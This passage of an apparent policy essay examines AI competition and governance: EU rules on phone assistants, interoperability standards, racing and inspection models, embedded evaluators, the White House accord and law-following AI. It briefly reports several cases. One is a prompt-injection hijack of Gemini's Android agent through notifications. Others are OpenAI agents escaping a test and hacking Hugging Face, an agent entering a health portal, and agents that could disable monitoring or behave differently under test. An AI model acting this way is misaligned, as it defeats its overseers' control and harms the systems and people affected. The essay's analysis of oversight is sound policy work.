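Apple does offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs, where the DMA doesn't require it to open the operating system. Mac users can already let other companies' software read the screen and control other programs, so Apple evidently thinks some people can manage that risk. Phones are different in some ways, since people carry them everywhere and use them to approve payments, but this justifies careful safeguards rather than exclusive access for one company's assistant.

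According to Laurence's *Siri AI en Europe*, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thinks Apple is using the delay to turn customers against the rules, and he doesn't expect Siri AI on European iPhones before February 2027. Techopedia's *European Union Delays Make Siri AI Ground Zero* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has had "constructive" talks with Apple's Tim Cook. But Apple had announced neither an agreement nor a date by early November, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*.

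### Which dangers certification can reduce

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, makes a similar objection to the Android decision, saying that phone makers vet assistants today and that the Commission is removing this protection. Apple (2026) also objected to the draft measures for Android, warning of accidental recordings and conflicts with European cybersecurity rules. Both companies were responding at least partly to real dangers, but the final decision contains safeguards that the draft lacked.

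Certification should work well against careless developers, because a tester can check fairly easily whether an assistant asks before it deletes a photo album or pays for a holiday. Certification should also make it harder for dishonest developers to get deep access, although users who waive the requirement lose that protection.

Certification will work less well against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an assistant reads. A certifier can try known attacks, but criminals will invent new ones, and the developer may change the model a week after the test. Researchers at the security firm SafeBreach hijacked Gemini's own Android agent by prompt injection through phone notifications, without installing anything malicious on the device. Google has since fixed the weakness, but the attack shows that an assistant isn't safe merely because the phone's maker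 built it.

Certification doesn't cover ambient data, so an uncertified app could continuously receive sound, camera images and screen contents, with the same light consent prompts that Google's own services use. This looks like the weakest part of the decision, because someone could use a fake assistant to spy on a partner or an employee without controlling any other app. Google can ask the Commission to restrict the feature if it shows good cause, which it could probably do.

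EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, proposed in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) that deep access to a phone should require certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Google would then not have controlled the tests. However, most of that act's duties don't apply until December 2027, four months after Google has to open Android. An independent standard could still replace Google's tests later.

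### What earlier mandates achieved

The DMA also made Meta open WhatsApp and Messenger to rival messaging services, starting in March 2024. In November 2025, Meta announced that two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket, would be the first to connect to WhatsApp. Signal and Threema, established competitors that market themselves on privacy, had declined to take part because they thought connecting would weaken their protection of users.

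WhatsApp's European users also must opt in to messages from other services, so a small rival gains closer to 28 people than 100. The 80-unit gap also assumes that each person uses only one service. Anyone can install both Signal and WhatsApp for free and reach people on either, which makes a connection between them less valuable. The same may be true of connections between chatbots, but not of access to the deeper phone features, because a second assistant doesn't help much if it can't act on Android.

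British banking is a more encouraging example. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the country's nine largest current-account providers to let customers share their data with other companies, and to let those companies start payments, through a common interface. The service began in January 2018, reached a million users two years later and had more than 15 million by mid-2025. It gave users things they couldn't easily get by opening a second account, such as a single view of all their money. The financial regulator authorises the companies that connect, so the banks don't decide which ones are trustworthy enough.

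On this evidence, the Android decision has better prospects than messaging did, because it opens functions that rivals can't offer in any other way. But Google has more influence over who connects than the British banks do. Like the regional telephone companies after 1996, it also has to help competitors win its customers.

### How one company can control an open standard

A company can publish a system openly and still control it, as Google did with Android. Anyone can copy Android's core code, but phone buyers also expect Google's app store, which Google licenses on its own terms. In 2018 the European Commission found that Google had licensed the store only to manufacturers that installed its search app and browser and agreed not to sell phones running unapproved versions of Android. The General Court largely upheld the decision in 2022.

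A company could do something similar with an agent standard, even if the published standard stayed open to everyone. It might supply most of the engineers who maintain the standard, so that new versions suit its own products first. It might add useful functions that work only with its own model. Or it might run the directory where people look for agents and place competitors near the bottom.

Companies can also refuse connections from agents that use a shared protocol. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site for users, even though Amazon's cloud business was helping to steer A2A. Amazon may have had good reasons, since a shop needs to know whether it is dealing with a customer or an agent. But if the largest shops accept only their own agents, a common standard won't help other companies' agents much.

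Handing a standard to a foundation reduces these risks. Anthropic now can't charge rivals for using MCP, and if MCP's maintainers began to favour one company, rivals could continue with their own copy. The copy would be useful only if enough of them switched to it together, because an agent that follows a standard nobody else uses has nothing to connect to.

### Whether sovereignty depends on standards

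In *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* (2026), Eileen Donahoe and Konstantinos Komaitis argue that a country without its own frontier models can still govern itself if it controls how the parts of its AI systems fit together. Donahoe is a former American envoy for digital freedom, and Komaitis spent almost a decade at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. They think a government that can't afford to move its health or welfare systems to another supplier is dependent, whatever its legal status.

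They recommend that governments take part in the bodies that write AI standards, and demand open interfaces and portable systems when they buy AI. Governments should also regulate how models connect to tools and how people oversee those models, which they can do even if they can't regulate model training. They should keep their data in formats that any model can use, pay for open-source software that links models together, and join with other countries to insist on common standards.

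The advice on buying and data is the most practical, and it would have helped the NHS. A ministry can apply it in its next contract without waiting for a new law or an international agreement. Writing standards is harder for a small country, because most governments can't send engineers to every meeting as large companies can.

Open standards wouldn't protect a country whose possible suppliers all answer to the same foreign government. They would help more if the suppliers were under different governments. The earlier estimate of a 0.2% yearly chance of losing AI in that case assumed that all the work could move to another supplier at once. Common standards, regularly tested in practice, would make that assumption much more realistic.

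Donahoe and Komaitis also expect a large enough group of countries to be able to force global suppliers to comply. The EU has about 450 million people, yet Apple chose to withhold a major product from its iPhone users for now rather than accept the Commission's terms. Suppliers might be even more willing to withhold products from a smaller group. But Google is preparing to open Android while it appeals, probably because it can't withhold the features without also removing them from Gemini.

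## Safety rules shared by competing companies and states

Competition lets customers leave a supplier they dislike, but it can push AI companies to take risks that none of them would take without rivals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outsiders inspect their work, and the United States and China had agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. How well such promises hold depends on what a company or state gains by breaking them.

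### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back a model until it is safe or race to use it first. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Each company therefore races and gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

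A pledge changes none of these numbers. Now suppose an inspector catches a company that races with probability p, and the company then loses F. Racing alone pays 4 − pF on average, so holding back is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4 − pF, which simplifies to pF ≥ 1.

The same condition applies if the rival races, because 1 ≥ 2 − pF also gives pF ≥ 1. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to be at least 10, more than twice what the cheat could gain. With a 50% chance, it has to be only 2. Penalties are limited, since a court can't take more than a company owns and a government may hesitate to cripple a supplier its hospitals use. When the penalty can't be made large enough, better detection is often the only way to deter cheating. It also helps an honest company prove to its rivals that it isn't cheating.

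But inspectors make mistakes. If they have a probability q of wrongly punishing a company that held back, the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ 1. With p at 50% and q at 10%, the penalty F has to rise from 2 to 2.5. The payoff from racing alone matters even more. If it were 13 instead of 4, as it might be in the runaway race that Cotra fears, pF would have to be at least 10.

Rivals sometimes keep promises without an inspector because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose they choose every year whether to keep a promise, and one act of cheating leads both to race forever. The cheat gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. If each year counts δ times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain when δ is at least one half. Most companies are patient enough to meet that threshold. But the rival has to notice the cheating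 and still be able to respond, so a secret model or a decisive lead would remove this reason to keep promises.

### How an inspector could detect cheating

With common tests, every developer would know in advance what a model must pass. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials can learn a lot this way, but a developer can decline to take part.

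Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent some harms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model could do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which an outsider can't judge by questioning a chatbot. And a model may behave better when it detects a test.

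Incident reports let companies learn from one another's mistakes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, a small fine for the largest companies. The act also defines a critical incident so narrowly that it might not cover an agent that quietly entered a government website. Companies have been slow to disclose such incidents voluntarily. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned in August of an agent's intrusion into an Australian health portal and told Australia's government only on 10 September.

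Checks on large computing clusters could reveal a training run that a developer had not declared. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of each run, and an inspector would check that the fingerprints matched it. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips to break a rule, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). But the inspector would need a complete list of chips, which means tracking them from the factory, because chips in a hidden data centre would escape the check.

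The United States has moved away from such a system. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest computing clusters to the government, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in a September essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

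In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined details from METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes.

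OpenAI announced its own arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to escape human control. Their questions include whether training rewards such behaviour and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and manipulation.

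These investigations are useful, but they fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that the industry has no agreed standard for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

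The rules on interviews could matter more than the missing messages. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, who all think the structure makes it easy to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but they know how the company handles outside reviewers. Apollo does have the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

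Both companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it looks fairly independent by that standard, though the sum is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to judge. It is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help customers adopt Claude.

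### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. It describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, notes that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and gives auditors no detailed standards to test against.

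CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to see which companies have done nothing. But because the standards are internal, six companies could meet the deadline, each with different rules.

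The audit reports go to the board committees, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives them. Financial auditing is a discouraging precedent for a system in which the client hires the auditor and the public sees little. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. American law now restricts the other work that auditors can sell to companies they audit, and a public board inspects the auditors.

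OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan a common standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies originally wanted a federal role.

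Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA has powers that a voluntary club of AI developers would lack. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules. If an AI developer could leave the new authority and go on selling its models, expulsion would damage only its reputation.

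### What American states can enforce

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's existing laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

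Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, which could make F much larger than $1 million. But the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that his complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures, including one that its agents could disable monitoring. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that publishing less is safer. American aviation partly addresses this problem. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. AI law could offer similar protection to companies that report early, while punishing concealment heavily.

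Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who checks AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer could then have used the certificate as a defence if sued for injury or property damage. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but an injured person could have lost a case because a private body had made a mistake. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would have made auditors easier to hold to account without requiring developers to hire them.

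### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying the talks will "exchange views on risks and benefits", though the United States calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

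Before a round of talks in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models and to keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

An incident channel could prevent a serious misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid by itself, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But each government decides what to tell the other, so the channel wouldn't expose a secret training run, and p in the two-player example stays close to zero.

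Penalties are also harder to impose between states, because no court can fine both of them. A government could restrict trade, withhold chips or resort to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Sabotage could start the conflict that the rules were meant to prevent, so states would have to rely more on inspections.

Most other countries have little part in this. In a 2024 United Nations count cited by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, only seven states had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and a hundred had joined none. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Chesterman argues that reformers too often ask what "we" should do about AI without asking who has the power and motive to do it. He also thinks major international institutions are usually created only after a crisis, as the UN was, though states agreed fairly quickly to protect the ozone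 layer.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who sees the results | Who can penalise a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call for an agreed pace | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nobody |
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR and others chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic and METR; the public gets METR's edited reports | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI's evaluators | Four organisations chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI and the assessors; the public gets part | Nobody directly |
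| White House accord | An internal team and a hired auditor | A committee of the company's board | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue | Neither country inspects the other | Each government, if the other tells it | Nobody |
| California's frontier AI act | The company reports its own incidents | State officials; the public sees the company's safety framework | The attorney general, in court |
| SB 813, as introduced | Private bodies licensed by the state | The private body and the company | The private body, by withdrawing its certificate |
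| AB 1405, as introduced | Auditors on a state register | The company that hired the auditor | Nobody; the bill is about auditors |

The arrangements with the best access to the models have no penalties, and the law that has penalties relies on companies' own reports. Combining that access with penalties would help more than another pledge. For instance, a state could require the largest developers to admit evaluators and give officials the unedited reports.

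### Whether companies should have to sell the AI they use themselves

Cotra has proposed two rules to stop one company from gaining unchecked power, and says a third party would have to verify both. The first would require a company to offer for sale any model it uses internally. Rivals could then use the leader's best AI in their own research, and a government could defend itself with the same model that might threaten it.

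But Cotra's rule would also arm criminals. Under it, Anthropic could not have restricted Mythos to organisations it chose. The company would have had to sell the model to anyone or stop using it, even if defenders needed a few months to repair the software flaws the model could find.

A narrower rule could require developers to sell to any buyer who passes a security check. Somebody would have to run the check, and a developer shouldn't be able to use it to reject competitors. The law would also have to deal with prices and delays. A company could comply on paper by charging $1 million a question, and if capability doubled every month, even a 30-day grace period would leave the company with AI twice as capable as anything its customers could buy.

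If the narrower rule still proved too dangerous, evaluators could at least tell the government what the internal model can do. This would warn officials, but they would still lack an equally strong AI to respond with.

### AI that obeys the law

Second, Cotra proposes that developers train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Developers would also need internal controls to stop a chief executive, or anyone else, from secretly training a model to do something different.

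In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break important laws for them, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They think this matters most in government, where an illegal act can do the most damage. Earlier scholars had imagined translating statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, much as the law already does with corporations.

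Such an AI could restore some of the protection that a state loses when AI replaces soldiers and officials. In the earlier example of 100 officers, an illegal order had a 0.6% chance of getting through. A hundred copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, so a model that refused 90% of the time would let the order through 10% of the time. Such a model would still be far better than one that always obeyed.

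The strongest objection is that whoever controls the law would control the AI. A president with a loyal legislature and court could make a seizure of power legal, and the AI would then help him. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize constitutional law, which gives some protection because constitutions are harder to change than statutes. But judges interpret constitutions, and politicians can replace judges, as Honduras's Congress did before the court upheld the law that created Próspera.

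Law also has gaps, which is partly why Amodei rejected the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term. A model that only followed the law would come close to what the Pentagon wanted. It would differ mainly in judging for itself whether an order was lawful, instead of relying on the executive's lawyers. This would help guard against plainly illegal orders, but it would also give the model and the company that trained it considerable influence over orders whose legality is disputed.

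A sensible default would be for the AI to wait for a court to rule before doing anything irreversible whose legality is in serious doubt, though an army under attack couldn't always wait. Companies that sell abroad would also need to decide what a model should do when one country's law requires what another's forbids.

These problems are reasons to use law-following AI alongside human officers and independent courts, and to pass clearer laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons before governments depend on such AI. They are weaker reasons to choose AI that obeys its owner instead.

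### Fewer developers or more

Safety and the dispersal of power can conflict. Suppose each developer of very capable AI has a 2% chance per year of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 6% with three developers and about 33% with 20. Regulators can also watch three companies more closely than 20. But if there are only three, the public depends on them, and three executives can plan something in secret much more easily than 20.

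Cotra sees the same difficulty in keeping several companies at the same level. It would stop any one of them from dominating, but a closer race would leave each with less time to make its AI safe. Two of OpenAI's leaders, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, have instead emphasised the benefits, writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" because more people can then help society prepare for AI's harms (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Their argument favours releasing AI widely, which is also how OpenAI makes money. It is fairly persuasive for ordinary harms such as fraud, where many people can improve defences. It is less persuasive for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one misuse might be enough.

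Costly rules can also keep newcomers out. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.05% of a $40 billion computing budget like Anthropic's, but 20% of a start-up's $100 million budget. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House accord gives large developers this kind of advantage over newcomers. The large developers already have the safety teams and board oversight the accord describes, and its text says the measures may make sense as law later. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US competition and consumer protection regulator, has warned against letting companies use safety to lobby for a "moat" around themselves.

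Safety rules can weaken competition, but this is avoidable. California's frontier AI act places its heaviest duties only on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A government could also pay for audits of small companies whose models turn out to be dangerous, which would be a small expense compared with the loss of competition.

### When a joint pause looks like a cartel

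Amodei's second step, coordination on pace, has a different legal problem. If rivals agree to delay their next models by six months, they get more time for safety work, but they also get six more months to sell their old models without better competition. Customers can't easily tell which was the purpose.

American courts have been unsympathetic to private agreements of this kind. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors may not decide together that competition itself is harmful. An agreement on common safety tests would be easier to defend than one on release dates, since any company could release its system once it passed.

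Cooperation on safety can also delay safety measures. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay devices that cut pollution. No company wanted to fit a costly device before the others did, and the programme let them ensure that none did. The carmakers settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that meet regularly to discuss standards, as the accord provides, might similarly agree on whatever the least careful member will accept.

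Congress could remove much of the legal risk by authorising joint safety limits under public supervision. The law should limit how long each pause lasts, bar the companies from discussing prices and customers, and let a company outside the group challenge a rule that excludes it. Without this supervision, the public would have to trust the companies' motives.

### Who should run the system

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and more effective methods, and could hire the technical staff that governments struggle to attract.

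Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, developers choose who regulates them and might pick the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove a bad regulator's licence, but a bad regulator is hard to spot when disasters are rare. If a lax regulator supervised five developers, each with a 3% chance of a serious accident per year, there would still be about a 47% chance of no serious accident in five years (0.97^25). The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' work directly, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

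Others want a single public project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A single project could end the race between American companies and might protect its secrets better. An international version could resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states jointly fund.

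But a national project wouldn't end the race with China, and might speed it up by convincing China's leaders that the United States wanted to dominate. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued against merging Western AI development into a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. An international project would spread that power more widely, but its members would have to agree on who commands it, and the most advanced countries would have to share what they know.

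The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to keep private companies in charge of AI development. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in the leading AI companies, while their home government regulates them and protects investors' rights. He thinks this is more feasible than an AI version of the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, which many countries set up to run communications satellites, because it builds on companies, laws and markets that already exist.

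Broad ownership could also reduce international rivalry. If foreigners owned $800 billion of a $2 trillion company, their governments would have more to lose from sabotaging it and something to gain from its success. Anthropic's stock market listing in November was a small step toward broad ownership, because the public can now buy its shares.

Owning shares in an AI company does not guarantee control over it, though. Special voting shares like those that protect founders at Meta and Palantir could leave millions of foreign investors with dividends but no control. The home government could still seize the company or cut off foreign customers, whatever it had promised shareholders. People too poor to invest would get neither money nor votes unless governments bought shares for them. Bostrom's model therefore does more to share the profits of AI than control over it, and it would still need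 evaluators with the right to inspect the company and an authority able to act on their findings.
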